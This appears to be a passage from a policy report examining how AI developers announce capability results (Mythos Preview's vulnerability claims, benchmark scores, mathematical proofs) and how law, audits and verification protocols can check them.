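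- On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. The evaluation group METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for the next version, Sonnet 3.7, was only 0.24.
- Meta used very poor elicitation on some cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated them with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
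- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, giving the model one attempt per task. After allowing several attempts, it reported about 0.72.

The best of several attempts is often the better measure in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a person planning harm can keep trying and choose the attempt that works. In marketing, the same measure can make a model look more capable than it is.

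The analysis also criticized companies for rarely explaining which results would have worried them. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and scored close to the maximum on a fourth, but it kept o3 below the High threshold without explaining what score would have changed that decision.

The examples show how large the error can be but not how common it was. The analysis presented them as hand-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. Better elicitation doesn't always reveal a dangerous model. For example, Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, although the company's tests were too weak to rule them out.

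A claim that a model falls below a threshold therefore needs more evidence than a precautionary label does. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* states that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High" in cybersecurity. That claim is reliable only if the tests came close to the model's best performance. For the next Codex model, OpenAI used the wording "cannot rule out", which requires only that the tests left room for doubt.

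One weakness of the precautionary wording is that a developer can keep using it without ever settling the question. OpenAI was still "treating" new models as High in biology in February 2026, seven months after ChatGPT agent's release. This matters little for users as long as the safeguards are in place, but it leaves outsiders unsure whether the company has learned more about the risk.

### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

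On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It restricted the model because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker break in or cause damage. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, as Rathod (2026) pointed out in a blog post on the system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without also selling the model.

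Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a programme to give Claude Mythos Preview to defenders. The announcement's main claim was that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every leading operating system and browser. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The maintainers had fixed both.

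In the accompanying technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) were more careful. They wrote that they were "unable to state with certainty" that all these flaws were of high or critical severity. They were extrapolating from 198 reports checked by hired experts, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. That was a reasonable basis for an estimate, but the announcement presented the estimate as a finding.

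Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that the test imitated only part of the browser and left out some of its main defences. A critic later noted that Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of runs, but nearly always using the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the rate fell to 4.4%. The comparison still shows a big improvement over Opus 4.6, but it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could break into an ordinary user's Firefox 72% of the time.

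More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding them made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

### Who received the model

Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. At the announcement, Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

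By July it had added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Cyber Magazine (2026). In August Anthropic put a successor, Claude Mythos 5, into its security product. In October it opened a programme through which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

Anthropic disclosed the capabilities in stages for safety reasons. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Giving early access to companies that maintain widely used software fits that aim, since they could protect many other people. But for months only organisations Anthropic had chosen could test the claim on the model itself, and sceptics without access could examine only the few published flaws.

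### Using a hash to prove possession later

Anthropic offered outsiders one way to check part of the claim afterwards. For some of the flaws it was keeping secret, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The method has three steps:

1. The developer describes the flaw in a file, runs the file through a public hash function and publishes the resulting string.
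2. It keeps the file secret while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the contents.
3. It then publishes the file. Anyone can run the same function on it and check that the two strings match.

Changing one character of the file would produce a completely different string. The developer also can't prepare two files with the same string and choose later which to reveal. With the 224-bit version of the SHA-3 function that Anthropic used in April, finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make. A match therefore proves that the developer had exactly that file when it published the hash.

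A hash proves nothing about the quality of the file. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their files "could be empty" for all a reader could tell at the time. Even after the file is published, experts have to confirm that the flaw is real, and the hash can't show whether a model or a person found it. The April post also contained only 15 hashes, too few to confirm a claim about thousands of flaws.

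In May Anthropic started a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes what each file contains, including the affected project, a description of the flaw and the severity ratings. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash. Without that rule, a developer could post hashes for many doubtful findings, reveal the good findings and quietly delete the other hashes.

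The dates are less reliable than the hashes. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public, which is the only date an outsider can verify. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the two dates may be weeks apart.

### The UK tests and the sceptics

The best independent evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It had early access and had been running the same tests on AI models since 2023, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. This let it compare Mythos Preview with older models under similar conditions.

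The AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within about a week of the announcement. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level security puzzles, a level no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

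The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that the tests backed up Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. The tests do support the broader claim of a big advance in hacking ability, but they used puzzles and practice networks, so they didn't check how many unknown flaws the model had found in real software.

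The institute's results also show how quickly a finding of inability can become outdated. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested a month later, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Performance had also kept rising up to the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the April results probably understated what the model could do with more tokens.

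Sceptics tried to replicate Anthropic's published findings without Mythos. The security company AISLE tested small, cheap, downloadable models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that these models "recovered much of the same analysis", and argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* described this and another replication as evidence that Anthropic's lead was smaller than its publicity suggested.

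The AISLE test was much easier than the original task. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the small models received the relevant section of code and hints about what to look for. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in whole projects. A reader quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the small models recognised the flaw in all 18 trials on faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 trials on sound code. If one section of code in a thousand had a serious flaw, that error rate would produce about 666 false alarms for every real find.

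Stanislav Fort of AISLE replied in comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that critics were confusing "toy experiments" with his company's real system. He said the system had found previously unknown flaws in well-tested software, including curl and OpenSSL, and sometimes did better than Mythos. His argument is stronger than the replication, but it comes from a competitor and concerns a product rather than small models working alone.

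Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos's skill at turning flaws into complete, working attacks. Neither replication tested this skill, and The Decoder noted that both left open the possibility that Mythos had an advantage in it. Sceptics could therefore be right that cheaper systems find many of the same flaws, and Anthropic could still have had good reason to restrict the model.

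### The charge of marketing

Security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Others suspected that the company was building excitement about an unfinished product before selling shares to the public.

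Defenders of Anthropic replied that warning business customers about an extremely dangerous product is an unusual way to sell it. They also pointed out that Anthropic publishes mistakes of its own that outsiders would have struggled to find. Neither argument settles much, because a company can benefit from a frightening claim that is also true. The UK tests are better evidence than guesses about Anthropic's motives. They don't support Schneier's flat denial, but they don't refute it, because they didn't compare models at finding flaws in real software. His complaint about missing details was fair, even though Anthropic had a good reason to withhold many of them.

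### Counting the fixes

Over the following months, outsiders could start checking the claim against repaired software. In mid-April, the security company VulnCheck could link only one publicly catalogued vulnerability to Glasswing, according to CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026). That count came too early to mean much, because maintainers had barely had time to respond. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's public dashboard.

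VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, was much harsher, calling the result "a staggering failure". In the ledger, it counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that another 193 were still waiting to be sent. Anthropic put the total number of findings its models had flagged at 37,966.

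Comparing 217 with 37,966 is misleading because the larger number counts candidates, most of which nobody had reviewed or reported, and maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. The smaller number is also incomplete. Anthropic (2026) listed 629 findings for which maintainers had released a fix, about 12% of the 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to VulnCheck's use of the ledger's "fixed" status, which covers only 217 of the 629. He also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that neither total includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

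The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reported only 15 new fixes between early September and November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Fixes were still slow compared with the number of new reports, but the dashboard's figures don't suggest that they had almost stopped.

VulnCheck also misread the growth in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings. The duplicates are a different problem for Anthropic, since they made up more than a fifth of the ledger and suggest that the total of 37,966 includes many repeats. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November after discovering duplicates.

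VulnCheck also argued that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because the programme was meant to fix them before attackers could use them.

Its criticism of the quality figures is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings were real, but this applies only to the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of all candidates. The figure also counts flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The severity ratings are even more doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers agreed with Claude far less often than Anthropic's own contractors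 had in April, so the original claim of "thousands" of high-severity flaws now looks less secure.

Human review remains the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided. When Anthropic sends unchecked reports, volunteers like Stenberg are the first people outside the company to check its claims.

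## What law and proposed standards ask of a claim

US law generally lets a developer announce what a model can do before anyone outside the company has tested it. But the developer needs evidence for what it tells customers. It can also be liable for misleading investors or, in California, for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Mathematicians and auditors have proposed stricter standards, but no law requires developers to follow them.

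### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim about a product before it publishes the claim. Under this policy, which dates from 1984, the evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that writes "tests prove" must have such tests.

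A company that advertises a claim before testing it breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true. But the FTC considers a formal complaint "often inappropriate" in that case, so a developer may face no penalty.

The rule also covers implied claims that a reasonable reader would infer from an advertisement. Meta's Llama 4 announcement might have fallen short, because a reader could reasonably have assumed that the experimental version's score applied to the model Meta released.

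In 2025 the agency applied the rule to Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, to distinguish research abstracts written by people from ones written by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from the students' published tests, which also contained less favorable results.

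| Result | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 98.3% | Academic texts that the model classified correctly |
| 74.5% | Non-academic texts, by people and by AI, that it classified correctly in its best test |
| 53.2% | AI-written, non-academic texts that it recognised as AI-written |

Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other ordinary prose, so the first figure was of little use to them. But the agency's own summary was also inaccurate. The FTC announced that the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content was 53%, and its head of consumer protection said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% is only the share of AI-written texts the model caught. If the 74.5% comes from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model also correctly identified about 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), whereas a coin toss would misclassify half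 of them. The like-for-like comparison is between 98.3% and 74.5%, which still shows a serious exaggeration.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued its final order on 21 August 2025. The *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". The company must keep its test data and protocols, its reasons for thinking the data suit customers' needs, records of how it kept training data out of the tests, and any results that cast doubt on a claim. The order imposes no fine, but each violation of it could cost Workado up to $53,088.

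Workado only has to keep this information, though an outsider would need much of the same information to check a benchmark score. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include it. Two advocacy groups also asked the agency to make Workado submit its tools for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order was already sufficient.

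A careful in-house test can therefore satisfy the rule, but it is less clear what counts as careful. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing but would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

### Whether a research announcement is advertising

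The FTC Act covers deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", so a company can't avoid it by labeling an advertisement as research. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* offers some guidance on borderline cases. The court treated a condom maker's informational pamphlets as commercial speech because of three features in combination: the company conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to specific products, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them.

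By that reasoning, a launch post that puts benchmark scores beside an invitation to use the model is almost certainly advertising, while a paper that proves a theorem with an unreleased model probably isn't, even if the company benefits from the publicity. Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems falls between the two. It was a social media post about mathematics, but Weil was an OpenAI executive describing what GPT-5 had done, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.

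If OpenAI used the Navier–Stokes proof in an advertisement for a public model, it would need evidence for whatever the advertisement implied about that model's abilities.

Because the rule applies only to objective claims, it gives developers a reason to be vague. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" would be hard to challenge because he gave no definition to test it against. A developer that publishes an exact score for an exact version gives readers much more information but also takes on more legal risk.

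### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it.

The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to do this in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

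Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer could fail the second condition by relying on a poor test, even if it honestly believed that its model could not help with a cyberattack. To decide whether a safety claim was reasonable, a court would have to consider how much effort the developer had put into elicitation.

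Precautionary labels should be easy to defend under this rule, because a developer that says "we cannot rule it out" isn't claiming that the model is safe. The rule could in principle also apply to a developer that exaggerates danger to impress customers. But it doesn't cover most of the disputed claims about mathematics, chatbot rankings or biology, because they were not about catastrophic risk.

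### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, but US securities law already applied to the company when it sold shares privately. The law's main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5, bars a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with trades in its shares. It also bars half-truths, which mislead readers by leaving out a fact they need. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

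When a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, many more people can sue it. It must also make regular public filings and meet a stricter rule for its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought those shares can sue over a material falsehood in the document without proving that the company intended to deceive. For other statements, shareholders still have to show intent or recklessness, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

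A two-point error in a benchmark score would rarely matter much to investors, but a false claim about what a product can do without human help might. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

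A statement like Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview would now deserve more care. The announcement presented an estimate of the number of serious flaws as a finding, and an estimate can become a half-truth when its basis is left out. The technical post did explain the basis, and this would help Anthropic's defence because any investor could have read it.

A stock market listing alone is unlikely to change how developers announce results. Meta had been listed for many years when it promoted Llama 4 with the score of a model it was not releasing. Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, so it does not cover most of the scientists, customers and rival developers who might rely on a claim.

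### The objection to "market timelines"

Mathematicians have tried to set a stricter norm through professional pressure. In September 2025, about 60 people attended a conference on mechanised mathematics in Leiden, the Netherlands. A working group of 16 then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

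The declaration, dated 2 June, objects to companies announcing results in press releases or blog posts, often without a research paper or the information that experts need to evaluate the work. According to the working group, this practice "seeks publicity for new results on market timelines", before other mathematicians have had time to assess them. The group also complains that such announcements exaggerate the tools' role and undervalue the earlier human work, and that companies use particular mathematical tasks as evidence of their products' general reasoning ability.

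Alper and colleagues ask collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of one another. Those standards include disclosing the tools and computing resources used, making a real effort to credit earlier work, and publishing in peer-reviewed venues. They also say that people must take responsibility for the correctness of a result, even if a machine produced it, and that companies should let employees and contributors speak openly about corporate policies. The request is addressed to collaborations, so it is less clear how it applies to a company that works only with its own staff.

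Nobody can enforce these proposed standards. The working group acknowledges that mathematicians don't have the standing in corporate decisions that they have in universities and public policy. It suggests that mathematicians consider a developer's conduct when choosing tools, and that funders do the same when judging joint projects with industry. That gives companies some incentive to cooperate, particularly if they want to hire mathematicians or need their praise.

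One objection is that the norm would slow research. Peer review in mathematics often takes a year or more. Will Sawin found an explicit value for the exponent soon after OpenAI announced its unit distance proof in May 2026, which he could not have done if the company had kept the proof private until a journal accepted it. Refereeing also adds little certainty to a theorem that Lean has checked. The declaration accepts some delay, and advises individual mathematicians choosing tools that preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results."

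The objection is strong against a rule of silence until publication, but the declaration accepts blog posts and press releases in "a valuable supporting role". The checks that Lean can't do, such as tracing credit and making a proof readable, may also take much less than a year. Nine mathematicians traced the sources of the unit distance proof and rewrote it in about two weeks. A delay of a few weeks would address many of the complaints and do only modest harm to research, though a company might lose priority if a competitor were close behind.

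### What OpenAI committed to

On 21 September, after the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised its own mathematicians. The company had sought outside advice on how to release the results.

The advisers were nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had both reviewed the unit distance proof. OpenAI had first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, AGMAI, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. One member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they had signed nothing that limited their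 public statements, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". The group's task was to advise on the release, not to check the proofs.

OpenAI released the results on 6 October with a statement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice and public recommendations, and it made several commitments:

- It put the manuscripts in a public repository on the website GitHub, with procedures for revising and citing them.
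- It would keep looking for a repository hosted by the mathematical community that met the group's guidelines.
- In future releases, it would improve the papers' citations, explanations and presentation.

These commitments address the complaints about credit and readability, but none sets a waiting period or requires an outsider to check a proof before release. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the 722 manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, and that about half were unverified when OpenAI published them. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14.

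Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is a poor estimate of the share with errors, since nobody could have read them all in a few days. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker Liu presents in the same notes, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Those 11 were case studies, so they don't show how common mistakes are either. Through the revision procedure, OpenAI could at least correct mistakes publicly.

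The Association for Human Mathematics, a group founded that September to defend mathematics as a human activity, rejected the whole exercise. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), it pointed out that AGMAI had begun its advice by saying companies should not test advanced problems on internal models at all. It accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research".

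That is too harsh on the release, because OpenAI already had many of the results when it asked for advice, and AGMAI had agreed to advise on releasing them. It may be a fair complaint about the testing. OpenAI's count went from "more than 100" problems on 21 September to 372 families on 6 October, which suggests that the testing continued, although OpenAI may have counted different things each time.

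On 15 October the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The programme gives experts a reason to do work that few would otherwise have time for, but two of its three funders are developers whose results need checking.

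### How many claims a reader can check

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. He or she used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each claim from the information released with it alone. Only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. Most failures came from ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure or a lack of access to the context of the evaluation. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address these problems.

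The other 79% were not necessarily false. The audit was a small proof of concept, and the percentage depends on the chosen documents and the rubric. Mahule's larger audit, *From Claims to Compliance*, used a more lenient scale. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards and 24 benchmark reports, and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. That is worrying for outsiders who have to rely on a developer's word that a model is below a danger threshold.

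OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 on FrontierMath has all three of the common failures that Chaudhury found. Its September 2026 score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 does better.

| Possible failure | o3: over 25% on FrontierMath | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous wording | "o3" meant a preview version that differed from the model OpenAI later released under that name | The opening of the launch post did not mention that the score came from an adapted harness |
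| Incomplete procedure | OpenAI mentioned "aggressive" computing settings but gave no budget, number of attempts or set of problems | OpenAI disclosed that it gave the best score at any effort setting, and ARC Prize published results for six settings on two harnesses |
| Missing access | The public had no o3 model for almost four months, and most of the problems were private | ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, ran the tests itself |

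A reader could not have verified the o3 score when OpenAI announced it. A reader who also finds ARC Prize's results can verify the Astra score. An auditor who looked only at the launch post would probably fail the Astra score too, and OpenAI could have fixed that by naming the harness and giving the standard score in the same sentence.

A developer can fully disclose a test that doesn't support its claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. Workado would have failed the last question, even though the source of its 98.3% figure was easy to trace.

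### Assurance levels for audits

Some facts, such as the details of a model's security, will never be suitable for publication. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors inspect this material in confidence and publish their conclusions. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since a thorough audit can find that its safeguards are poor.

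At AAL-1, which the proposal describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all developers of leading models. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. The two higher levels are not yet feasible.

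Assurance levels would be useful in announcements, because "independently tested" can mean anything from a few days with the public product to months inside the company. A developer that wrote "audited at AAL-1" would tell readers that the auditor had taken a good deal on trust. The proposal also calls for audit findings to list the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions change. An expiry rule would have helped buyers of o3, because the model's independent ARC-AGI-1 scores came from the preview version.

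However, these audits would cover safety and security. Auditors would check a claim that a model refuses to help with weapons, but they would have no particular reason to check a chatbot's ranking or whether a theorem was new.

Paying for audits is another difficulty. AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. Free audits won't be enough if every large developer needs one regularly. Brundage has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund instead.

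### The Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the claim that an AI agent achieved a result through its own research. An agent might instead get a high score because the answer was already in its training data or easy to work out from public sources. The paper's Discovery Certification Protocol is meant to detect this by giving other agents the same starting point.

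Before the research begins, the developer registers the model, the information it will start with, its budget and the scoring rules. The audit then has up to three stages, called gates:

1. **Is the result useful?** The result must beat a baseline by a set margin on data that the agent has not seen.
2. **Could an agent get there without the research?** Fresh copies of the agent receive the same starting information and every web page the original agent read. They don't receive its notes or its experimental measurements. If any copy reaches essentially the same score by any valid method, the claim fails.
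3. **Did the experiments help?** This optional gate compares pairs of agents that continue from the same point. One gets true experimental results and the other gets uninformative replies.

A result that passes the first two gates earns a "Core" pass, and one that passes all three earns "Evidence". For the second gate, suppose that none of *n* independent copies succeeds. The upper limit on the chance that a new copy would succeed is then

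1 − α^(1/*n*),

where α is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. With α = 0.01 and 96 copies, the limit is 4.68%, just under the 5% that the protocol's trials allowed. This doesn't prove that an easier route is impossible. If each copy had a 1% chance of finding one, all 96 would still miss it about 38% of the time (0.99⁹⁶).

Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on two small data-analysis tasks. In each, an agent had to complete a table showing how well 16 versions of an analysis performed. It started with two of the values, measured eight more and predicted the other six. None of the 96 copies matched the original agent's score on either task, so both results received a Core pass. That isn't very surprising, because the copies lacked the eight measurements that the original agent had put straight into its table. The trials show that the procedure works, but they are weak evidence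 that it can identify an insight.

These audits also show why a single success can mislead. When fresh agents were free to make the measurements, they reached the original score in only 9 of 30 attempts on one task and 16 of 30 on the other. The third gate was inconclusive for both tasks. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which would require an independent authority.

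The protocol could help check whether a model learned an answer from someone's unpublished work. The copies use the same model, so if the answer were already in its training, at least one of them might produce it without doing the research. But the protocol needs a result with a numerical score, which a proof or a strange row of DNA repeats doesn't naturally have. It could also be expensive. A 5% limit with α = 0.01 requires at least 90 copies, each with the full original budget. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, at $6.5 million in tokens per copy, that would cost about $585 million. Scholars would also still have to search the literature to establish historical priority.

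### The auditors promised under the White House accord

The most concrete plan for outside checking comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

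The auditors will therefore probably examine internal controls, the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to manage risk. They might check that a safety team exists, that it has the authority the company says it has, and that staff follow the required steps before releasing a model. These checks would make it harder for a company to describe safeguards it doesn't use.

Under the reported terms, the auditors wouldn't have to rerun a benchmark, confirm that a discovery is new, find out how much people helped a model with a proof, or approve an announcement before it goes out. The accord could still improve announcements if the minimum standards require companies to control their public claims, for example by having the researchers who did the work approve the wording. That step would probably have prevented OpenAI's Erdős mistake of October 2025.

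The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors' job will be unclear at first. The companies also choose the auditors, and Reuters does not report who will see the findings. If only the companies and the government see them, customers and researchers will know that an audit took place but not what the auditors found.

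## How competition affects whether claims are qualified

A developer with an unchecked result can legally announce it without qualification, announce it as provisional, or wait until outsiders have verified it. Competition makes waiting riskier, because a rival may announce first.

### A model of the three choices

Suppose a developer has a result that no outsider has checked, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. Being first with a correct result earns the developer 100 points, which roughly represent the customers, investment and prestige it brings. If the developer labels the claim provisional, a correct result earns only 80 points, but a wrong one loses 40 points instead of 200. If the developer waits for an independent check, the check will catch any error, but there is a 30% chance that a rival gets there first and the developer earns nothing.

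| Choice | Calculation | Average payoff | If a wrong unqualified claim costs 300 | If the rival's chance is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announce without qualification | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 | **70** | 60 | 70 |
| Announce with a label | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 40 | 68 | **68** | 68 |
| Wait for verification | 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 | 63 | 63 | **81** |

The numbers are illustrative, and the original payoffs are so close that small changes to the numbers change their ranking. Raising the loss from an error to 300 makes the label the best choice, and cutting the rival's chance to 10% makes waiting best.

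The best choice also depends on the chance of error. With the other numbers at their original values, announcing without qualification is best if that chance is below about 11%, using the label is best between 11% and 20%, and waiting is best above that. OpenAI's First Proof entries fall in the middle range, since one of the six proofs (about 17%) that the company thought likely to be correct was wrong. A Lean check almost eliminates the chance of error in a proof and can now take less than a day, so a developer risks little by waiting for it.

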